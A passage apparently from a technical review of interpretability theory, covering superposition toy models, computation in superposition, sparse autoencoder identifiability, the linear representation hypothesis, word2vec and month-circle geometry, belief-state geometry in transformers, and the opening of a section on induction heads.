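Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. To read the feature back, the network measures how far h points along that direction, adds an adjustable constant bᵢ, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart loses a lot if it can't detect floppy ears, for example, so that feature would have a high I.

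Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapted Saxe and colleagues' analysis of linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out. The second is the loss from interference, which occurs when two directions overlap and one feature's activity changes the value read for another. In a linear network, storing an extra feature adds at least as much interference loss as it removes from the first sum, so the best solution stores the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest.

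The ReLU changes this when features are sparse. If only one feature is active, the interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)², so negative overlaps add nothing to the loss.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both matter equally. The network can store one feature and always output p for the other, which gives an expected loss of p(1 − p). It can also store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. If only one is active, the ReLU sets the negative reading for the other to 0, and both outputs are right. If both are active, they cancel, both outputs are 0, and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss is 2p².

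At p = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 with overlap and 0.25 if the network ignores a feature. At p = 0.1, the losses are 0.02 and 0.09. They are equal at p = 1/3. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the crossover drops to 1/12, because overlap now interferes with an important feature in order to represent a minor one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances and found the same kind of sudden switch between arrangements, which they compare to a phase change in physics.

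### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. With dense inputs, a network stored the two most important features at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If every direction has length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. When feature 1 is active with a value of 1 and b is zero, the network reads:

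| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Reading | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 |

Without the ReLU, the squared errors add up to 1.5. Shortening all five directions lowers the total to 0.6, which is also the average error across features if the network stores two and ignores three. With the ReLU, the large negative errors disappear and the total is only 0.19, even without shortening.

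A negative b can also remove the two remaining errors. If you lengthen every direction to about 1.2 and set b to −0.447, the output is exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. But an input of 0.5 then gives an output of 0.28. Training therefore produces a slightly negative b, which removes some of the interference without distorting weak inputs too much.

The arrangement fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength, each comes back as 0.19, and feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, comes back as 0.62. Sparsity makes this rare. In one experiment that produced a regular pentagon, each feature was active 5% of the time, so only about 10% of the inputs with any active features had more than one. If each feature were active half the time, the figure would be 84%.

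Elhage and colleagues measure how much room a feature gets by

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions like these, each corresponding to a regular shape. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is too elegant to be true of real networks. Real features also tend to occur together, which changes the shapes.

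### How many directions fit

Mathematicians had studied both parts of this problem before. Compressed sensing is the recovery of a long list of numbers from a much smaller set of measurements, and it often works if nearly all the numbers are zero. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns how many directions fit into a space if they only have to be nearly at right angles. An m-dimensional space holds only m directions at exact right angles, but random directions can provide at least

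N ≈ e^(ε²m/4)

with no overlap larger than ε. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, this guarantees about 2,200 directions with overlaps of at most 0.2, or 32 million with overlaps of at most 0.3.

Some overlap is unavoidable. However cleverly you arrange N directions, the average squared overlap between two different ones is at least

(N − m) / (m(N − 1))

which is close to 1/m when N is much larger than m. The pentagon meets this limit exactly, at 0.375. Small overlaps also add up. With 20 other features active in 768 dimensions, the typical interference on a reading is about √(20/768), or 0.16, and with 500 it is about 0.8. A network can therefore store millions of features only if it uses very few at a time.

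### Computing in superposition

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how cheaply a network can compute new features while everything overlaps. Their main task takes m yes-or-no features and computes the AND of every pair, meaning whether both are on. One neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1. But 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs. The cheaper design shares neurons:

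1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, and subtract 1 so that it becomes active only if at least two of them are on.
2. To find the AND of two particular features, average all the neurons that are connected to both.
3. If both features are on, all these neurons are active. If only one is on, a neuron in the group is active only when it happens to be connected to some other feature that is on, and this is rare because few features are on at once.

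For a fixed number of active features and a maximum error of ε, the number of neurons grows like this:

- 1/ε², times powers of log m, if each input feature has its own coordinate
- √m/ε², times powers of log m, if the input features are already in superposition

In a deep network the errors would grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce them. The width needed to imitate a circuit with m features per layer is then about m^(2/3), again times powers of log m.

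Those powers of log m can be enormous. The proof of the first bound uses on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, and for 1,000 features (log m)⁸ alone is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as m becomes very large and are of little use for understanding a network of ordinary size.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that the savings have a limit. A network whose weights take up B bits has at most 2^B possible settings, so it can compute at most 2^B different functions. Suppose it has to be able to put 1,000 features into any chosen order. There are 1,000! possible orders, so the weights need at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. A single n × n table of 8-bit weights holds 8n² bits, which means that n must be at least 33.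 More generally, computing m′ features in superposition takes at least on the order of

√(m′ log m′) neurons

for a broad class of tasks, even if the network may make some errors. Adler and Shavit also give a design that needs about √m′ × log m′ neurons, so the limit is nearly tight. It follows that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, far fewer than the exponential number they can store.

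Hänni and colleagues' design is consistent with this limit, even though it handles about m²/2 pairs with roughly √m neurons. It always computes every pair, so its weights don't have to record which pairs are wanted. The neuron count also leaves out the weights that later read off the answers.

Both papers show that suitable weights exist, which doesn't mean that training finds them. Adler and Shavit report that a later study found one of their techniques in small trained networks. The evidence from another toy model is less clear. Dan Braun and colleagues had built a network that appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with 50 neurons, because it had a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a quirk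 of the architecture that mixed the inputs, so that the network was really learning

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a table of small random-looking numbers. When they set M to zero, the advantage vanished. When they continued training a successful network without M, its loss went straight back up to that of the simple solution. Weights they derived from M alone also beat the simple solution, though they didn't do as well as the trained network.

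This is still disputed. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that the model probably does compute in superposition if training uses the fourth power of each error instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more heavily than many small ones, which makes training less likely to produce a network that ignores half the functions.

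### When sparse autoencoders find the right features

If networks do use superposition, a sparse autoencoder is a natural way to undo it because it has a large dictionary. The theoretical question is identifiability, meaning whether the activations determine one correct dictionary or several dictionaries fit them equally well.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the one correct set of features is the smallest set that could have produced the data. Each example must contain only a limited number of features, the features must be nearly at right angles, and the data must be varied enough to tell the features apart. The theorem holds even when there are more features than dimensions, and it doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance.

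Finding that set with an actual autoencoder is harder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder fully recovers the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where practically every input has at most one active feature, provided the dictionary is large enough and no two true features have a positive overlap. With less sparsity, features can shrink or vanish. For example, if two features stored in opposite directions have values 1 and 0.4, the stored number is 0.6, so the autoencoder recovers the first feature as 0.6 and the second as 0.

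*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a theorem for comparing two trained autoencoders without assuming that either is correct. If both rebuild the activations accurately from sparse codes, and each code is the best possible one for the dictionary items it uses, then under the theorem's other assumptions the two dictionaries must nearly match. In practice they often don't. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, one of several problems cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). Such autoencoders must violate at least one of the theorem's assumptions, and a mismatch between two training runs is a warning that the features are not yet reliable.

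Other failures come from the penalty itself. In *absorption*, a specific item takes over part of a general one. Suppose the word "lion" activates two true features at strength 1, "lion" and "begins with L", whose directions are at right angles. If a separate item represents each feature, the usual penalty is 2. A single item that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activation at strength 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41. The "begins with L" item then does not activate on "lion", and a researcher who trusted its description would conclude that the model had missed the first letter. Setting the wrong number of active items can also produce wrong features.

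A plausible dictionary doesn't prove that the network computed anything interesting, either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Using standard statistics, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotions. Sparse autoencoders can produce sensible-looking features from a network with random weights, perhaps because the network preserves sparse structure that was already in its input. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough random layer makes the AND of every pair of features readable, whether or not any later layer uses it.

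### Two explanations of scaling laws

Superposition also offers an explanation of why larger models have lower loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from Elhage and colleagues' toy model and uses weight decay to control how much the features overlap. With little overlap, the network stores the most frequent features and ignores the others, so the loss depends on how common the ignored ones are. With a lot of overlap, it stores nearly everything, and the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, so

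loss ∝ 1/m

for a wide range of feature frequencies. Doubling the width halves the part of the loss that a larger model can still remove. If engineers increase depth in step with width, the number of weights grows as the cube of the width, so halving this part of the loss takes about eight times as many weights.

Liu, Liu and Gore tested the idea on open language models by treating tokens as the features. A language model's output layer has a direction for every token. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so these directions must overlap. They found that the models were in the strong-overlap regime and that loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width.

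Eric Michaud and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). In their account, a network learns discrete skills, starting with the ones that are useful most often. If the k-th most useful skill matters with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+β), a network that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss of

Σ (k > n) 1/k^(1+β) ∝ 1/n^β

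Doubling the number of skills halves this loss when β = 1, but reduces it by only 7% when β = 0.1. The total loss can fall smoothly even when each skill appears suddenly, because it averages over many skills. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial dataset of many small puzzles that occur with different frequencies.

The formula is the same as for the toy model with little overlap, with skills in place of features. The strong-overlap account makes the riskier prediction because it fixes the exponent for width at 1, whereas β depends on the data and has to be measured or assumed. The results from open models therefore favour overlap as an explanation of the effect of width. But larger models usually also have more layers and more training, so comparing them doesn't isolate width. Overlap also doesn't explain sudden improvements on particular tasks, and overlap and the learning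 of skills could both contribute to the same curve.

### Are neurons clean after all?

Polysemantic neurons were an important reason for believing in superposition, but one of the researchers who first described them now thinks they were misread. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons, and they took this as a case of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) says that no later neuron reads that combination. After retraining the network with modern changes to its architecture but the same size and data, Cammarata found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

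Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were judged interpretable. Cammarata thinks that many neurons look polysemantic because they start with one idea and extend it during training. One neuron started with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations you count and on what you regard as one job.

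Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

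Other groups have found that neurons are fairly sparse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in MLP blocks are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

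This is good evidence against the view that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures and that researchers have to train an autoencoder before they can study a network at all. It doesn't refute the toy model, which predicts superposition only when features are sparse and outnumber the available dimensions. It also doesn't show that every concept has its own neuron, because an audit that starts from neurons can't count concepts that exist only as combinations of neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

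If each neuron stood for a single concept, the network may still need superposition elsewhere. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks, and all of them write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. If even a tenth of those neurons stood for separate concepts, their directions in the residual stream would have to overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) argues more generally that even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would have to interact through a narrow residual stream, so the weights would appear to connect some unrelated features.

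The number of neurons is a problem too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a forum post by a pseudonymous group, applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, 286,000 are too many for a person to read as an explanation of one token.

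## Can the arrangement of concepts inside a network be derived from its data?

A complete list of a network's features wouldn't explain how they are arranged. In language models, related concepts often have similar directions, different pairs of concepts can be separated by the same vector, and the months of the year lie on a circle. Theorists have derived several of these arrangements from the statistics of text. In one case, they calculated an intricate shape before finding it inside a transformer.

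### What "linear" means

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out to make this precise, because researchers were using it in three senses:

- *Subspace.* The step from "man" to "woman" has the same direction as the step from "king" to "queen".
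- *Measurement.* A linear probe can read the concept from the activations, such as whether a text is in English or French.
- *Intervention.* Adding a vector to the activations changes the concept. After "He is the", adding the male-to-female vector should shift the prediction from "king" to "queen".

A language model's output layer connects the three. Write λ(x) for the model's final activation on a text x, and γ(y) for the output direction of a word y. The logit of y is λ(x) · γ(y), so

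ln [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The subspace version leads to the measurement version because, if the female and male words in every pair differ by the same vector, a single probe along that vector measures gender for all of these words.

Intervening on a concept may require a different vector from the one that reads it. Suppose there are only two dimensions, the male-to-female difference is (1, 0) and the English-to-French difference is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0), the vector that reads gender, to the activation raises the log-odds of both a female word and a French word by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of a female word by 1 without changing the log-odds of a French word.

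Park and colleagues deal with this by redefining angles with a "causal inner product", which places concepts that can vary independently at right angles and makes the directions for reading and changing a concept coincide. They can choose the inner product because the model's predictions don't determine the geometry. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, you can transform the activations and output directions together without changing any probability. The ordinary angle between two concepts therefore has no guaranteed meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

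*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes linear representation, in which activations are a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover each feature accurately. Features may be linearly represented without being linearly accessible, because their directions overlap.

### From word counts to directions

The best-known example of linear structure comes from word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that predates transformers. It learns a vector for each word from which words appear near each other. These vectors can complete analogies by addition and subtraction. For example, king − man + woman is close to queen. Word2vec is not explicitly trained to do this. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, explained much of this structure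 by solving the training dynamics of a close approximation to word2vec.

Write Pᵢ for the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ for the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. If words were independent, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The central quantity is a table of departures from independence:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

The entry is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times that often, and −2 if they never appear together.

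Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors, and weighted the word pairs so that common ones don't dominate. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

(g/4) ‖WWᵀ − M‖²

where row i of W is the vector for word i and g is a fixed number. Training therefore tries to make the dot product of any two word vectors equal their entry in M. With 10,000 words and only 200 dimensions it can't match every entry, so the best solution keeps the 200 strongest components (eigenvectors) of M.

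The model learns the components one at a time, strongest first, and each grows along the same S-shaped curve as in Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks. A component of strength λ that starts at size s takes a time of roughly (1/λ) ln(λ/s²) to learn. Unlike the earlier result, this one needs only small random starting weights and makes no assumption about the data, although one step of the derivation isn't yet fully rigorous. The result also implies that stopping training early has much the same effect as using shorter vectors, since both leave out the weaker components.

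The team tested the theory on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In both word2vec and the simplified model, the first three components corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, neither model's components had an obvious meaning. The methods scored as follows on a standard set of analogies:

| Method | Analogies correct |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% |
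| Strongest components of M, calculated directly | 66.3% |
| Strongest components of ln(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), with negative entries set to 0 | 50.6% |
| Strongest components of ln(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) | 8.4% |

The last row is based on a 2014 result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, who proved that word2vec would reproduce this logarithm if its vectors had enough dimensions. M is close to the logarithm for most pairs, but the logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so a least-squares fit wastes its limited dimensions on those pairs. Levy and Goldberg's optimum is correct for unlimited dimensions but poorly predicts what word2vec learns with 200.

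Analogies work if attributes such as gender and royalty affect a word's neighbours independently, an explanation that Daniel Korchinski and colleagues developed in 2025. Suppose "beard" appears five times as often near male words as near female ones, whether or not the words are royal. The ratio is then the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". Likewise, "crown" appears more often near "king" than near "man", and more often near "queen" than near "woman", by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between "king" and "queen" therefore matches the difference between "man" and "woman" for every neighbouring word.

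In real text the match is only approximate. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference vectors for a given type of analogy combine a few strong components with a lot of noise. For verb pairs such as "went" and "going", many of the strong components relate to history or change over time. The components that training adds first are mostly signal, and those it adds later are mostly noise. This matters for interpretability because a direction that cleanly represents a concept may be a mixture of several things that training learned separately.

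Word2vec ignores word order, so it is very different from a modern language model. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the same kind of analysis to models that predict the next token, where concepts again emerge as the principal components of a table of text statistics.

### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit on a single line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions and can't be split into smaller features that are independent or never occur together. They trained a sparse autoencoder, grouped dictionary items with similar directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. When they inspected the results, they found that the days of the week and the months of the year form circles. Moving a model's activations along a circle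 predictably changed its answers to questions like "What is five months after November?", so the model uses these circles to calculate. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026), a forum post, reproduced the weekday circle in another model.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such shapes from a symmetry in M. They assume that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so it is the same for January and February as for June and July.

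Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the components are waves, for the same reason as in modular addition. The component of strength 1.8 is the same for every season, so it only moves the whole group. Two components have strength 1, one contrasting winter with summer and the other spring with autumn. Multiplying each by the square root of its strength, as the word2vec theory requires, puts winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71), evenly spaced around a circle. The last component has strength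 0.2 and contrasts winter and summer with spring and autumn. It moves the points alternately up and down by 0.22 in a third dimension, which gives the circle a slight ripple.

A sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as the years from 1700 to 2020, gives an open curve with ripples instead. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance at a scale σ, a wave with wavenumber k has amplitude

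√[2σ / (1 + σ²k²)]

Slow waves therefore dominate, which is why a plot of the top two components looks like a simple circle or arc, and why a linear probe can recover the year from a few components. The theory's bound on the probe's squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of components for years, but only in inverse proportion to its square root for positions on a map.

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from Wikipedia and compared the predicted shapes with word vectors and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. The match was good, and some of the mismatches made sense. The curve of years in the word vectors had kinks at the two world wars, which get far more coverage than other periods. "May" was out of place among the months because it is also a verb. In Gemma's activations it was back in place when the context made clear that it meant the month, but the theory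 doesn't account for context. The theory also usually gets the overall size of the shapes wrong, though not the relative sizes of their waves.

They then replaced every month-to-month entry in M with the value expected by chance. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, this changed only 144 of 625 million entries. The months, with "May" left out of the calculation, still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August"), and they carry enough information to put the months back in order. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle's survival is good evidence that it comes from an underlying variable, the time of year, that affects a large part of the vocabulary.

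### Same data, different shapes

The statistics of the data alone don't determine the arrangement. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy network from the superposition research to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia. Overlap between features is mostly noise in the original toy model, but here it can help because real words occur together. If "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" raises the network's output for "Christmas", which is usually right. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word present, but context improved the result in 81% of the test samples containing it.

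Using correlations in this way also lets the network use smaller weights. If the network gives each of 10,000 words its own full-length direction, the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If it projects the words onto the 1,000 strongest components of the data, the sum is 1,000. Weight decay therefore favours the second solution, in which the months form a circle and words cluster by meaning.

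Prieto and colleagues also used artificial data with 12 features correlated in a ring. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each its own dimension. The data was the same each time, so a theory that leaves out network size and weight decay can't predict which arrangement appears.

Circles can also arise without any such correlations, as in modular addition, where no two numbers occur together more often than any other two. Prieto and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another. The network's vectors for the cities contained a map, and a linear probe trained on some cities accurately located the others.

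A researcher therefore can't tell from a circle alone why it formed. It could reflect words that occur together, a quantity the network calculates with, or both. These cases are still consistent with the idea that representations follow data, since Wang, Yao and colleagues derived the waves in modular addition from how the answers shift with the inputs. But the relevant statistics have to include the task as well as the frequencies of the inputs.

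### The geometry of belief

Co-occurrence counts describe pairs of words, but good prediction often depends on a whole sequence. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started from the theory of optimal prediction. They assumed that a hidden Markov process generates the data. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer knows the rules but sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state, called a belief. After token x, the belief b changes to

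b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tₓ(i, j) / P(x)

where Tₓ(i, j) is the probability that state i emits x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the total probability of x under the old belief.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. State A always emits 0 and moves to B. B always emits 1 and moves to C. C emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to A. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 1, 0, 0 reasons like this:

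1. Before any token, each state has probability 1/3.
2. The first token is 1. A can't emit it. B emits it for certain, which contributes 1/3 to C, and C emits it half the time, which contributes 1/6 to A. These add up to 1/2, so dividing by 1/2 gives C a probability of 2/3 and A a probability of 1/3.
3. The next token is 0. A emits it for certain and moves to B, contributing 1/3. C emits it half the time and moves to A, also contributing 1/3. A and B now have probability 1/2 each.
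4. The next token is 0 again. Only A could have emitted it, so the process must now be in B, and the next token will be 1.

Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "101", the process must be in C, so the next token is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the second token after "101" is certain to be 0, while the second token after "10" is 0 only a quarter of the time. A network that merged the two beliefs would therefore make worse predictions one step later.

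With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. In the example above, the observer's belief reaches only a few points. For another three-state process, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the 64 numbers in its residual stream, and the predictions reproduced the fractal.

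Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so they also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. This kept the overall shape of the target but broke its link to the activations, and the regression's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. In a second process, where many beliefs share the same next-token prediction, distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). This second geometry was present in all the layers taken together, but not in any single layer.

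These results are impressive because the theory predicted a strange shape in advance. But the evidence comes from a probe, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs or find a circuit that updates them. Rick Goldstein chose the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, which shows that linearity isn't mathematically necessary. Linear beliefs must therefore come partly from how gradient descent finds solutions, which the theory of optimal prediction doesn't cover. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that architecture matters too, because attention modifies the ideal updating process and so changes the geometry that the theory should predict.

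Beliefs about a complicated world could need an enormous number of dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes at once and combined their outputs into single tokens. Each process had a three-dimensional latent space. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The activations of a transformer trained on these tokens came to occupy about 10 dimensions, with a separate, orthogonal subspace for each process. When the processes were not quite independent, the network still learned separate beliefs first, losing some accuracy, and added dimensions later. This is a reason to expect separate directions for separate concepts, at least where the concepts vary nearly independently.

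### From toy processes to ordinary text

Nobody can write down the hidden process behind English, so researchers have tried two workarounds. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a known process to otherwise ordinary text. While Gemma 2 2B wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before the process switched to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A smaller transformer, trained from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, had to infer which direction was active from the words alone.

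A linear probe on this transformer identified the right state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. The probe explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. But a probe on a control network, trained on text where the state jumped to any of the other seven, explained 41%. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the eight states, and their arrangement in a ring adds only a little.

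The evidence on how the network arranges the states is clearer. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first switch so that traces of a previous state couldn't create a false ring. A circle in the correct order explained 38% of the variation between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the correct order did not stand out. The ring was real but was not the dominant pattern, which is reasonable for a variable with so little influence on the text.

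In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, without knowing what to expect. Levinson grouped dictionary items with related directions and found 13 candidate groups whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single item did in at least one of two tests. No randomly assembled group passed either test.

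Only one of the five groups, whose corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, also did well when Levinson steered the model towards a chosen corner. But an evaluator could hardly recognise text from the second-person corner, and the group's steering score (0.419) was not far above the best random group's (0.358). Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they fall well short of what Shai and colleagues showed for toy processes.

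Categories and hierarchies are another gap. Karkada and colleagues list hierarchical geometry among the things their account doesn't explain. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park et al., extends the linear hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It represents a set of categories as a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon, derives a relationship between the hierarchy and its geometry, and tests it on more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum critique, objects that the right angles and polytopes the theory predicts appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. If so, finding them is weak evidence for the theory.

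Theorists don't yet have the right inputs for the most abstract concepts. The month theory works because months have names that a researcher can count, and the belief theory works because someone designed the hidden process. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. Truth has no fixed vocabulary, and nobody knows which hidden variables a model would have to track to predict it. Researchers can find such a direction and test what it does, but they can't yet calculate in advance where it should be.

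## Can theory predict when a mechanism will form during training?

The theories of feature geometry mostly describe the representations a network has at the end of training. Predicting when a mechanism will form is a harder test of a theory, and researchers have mostly tried it on induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. These heads are simple enough to analyse, and they form abruptly in nearly every transformer with two or more layers.

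### Two heads and a repeated sequence

Suppose a transformer has read A B C A B and has to predict the next token. The likely answer is C, because C followed B last time. Two attention heads in different layers produce this answer:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each token a record of the token before it. The C now carries the information that it came after a B.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B searches for a token that came after a B. It attends to the C and raises the logit for C.

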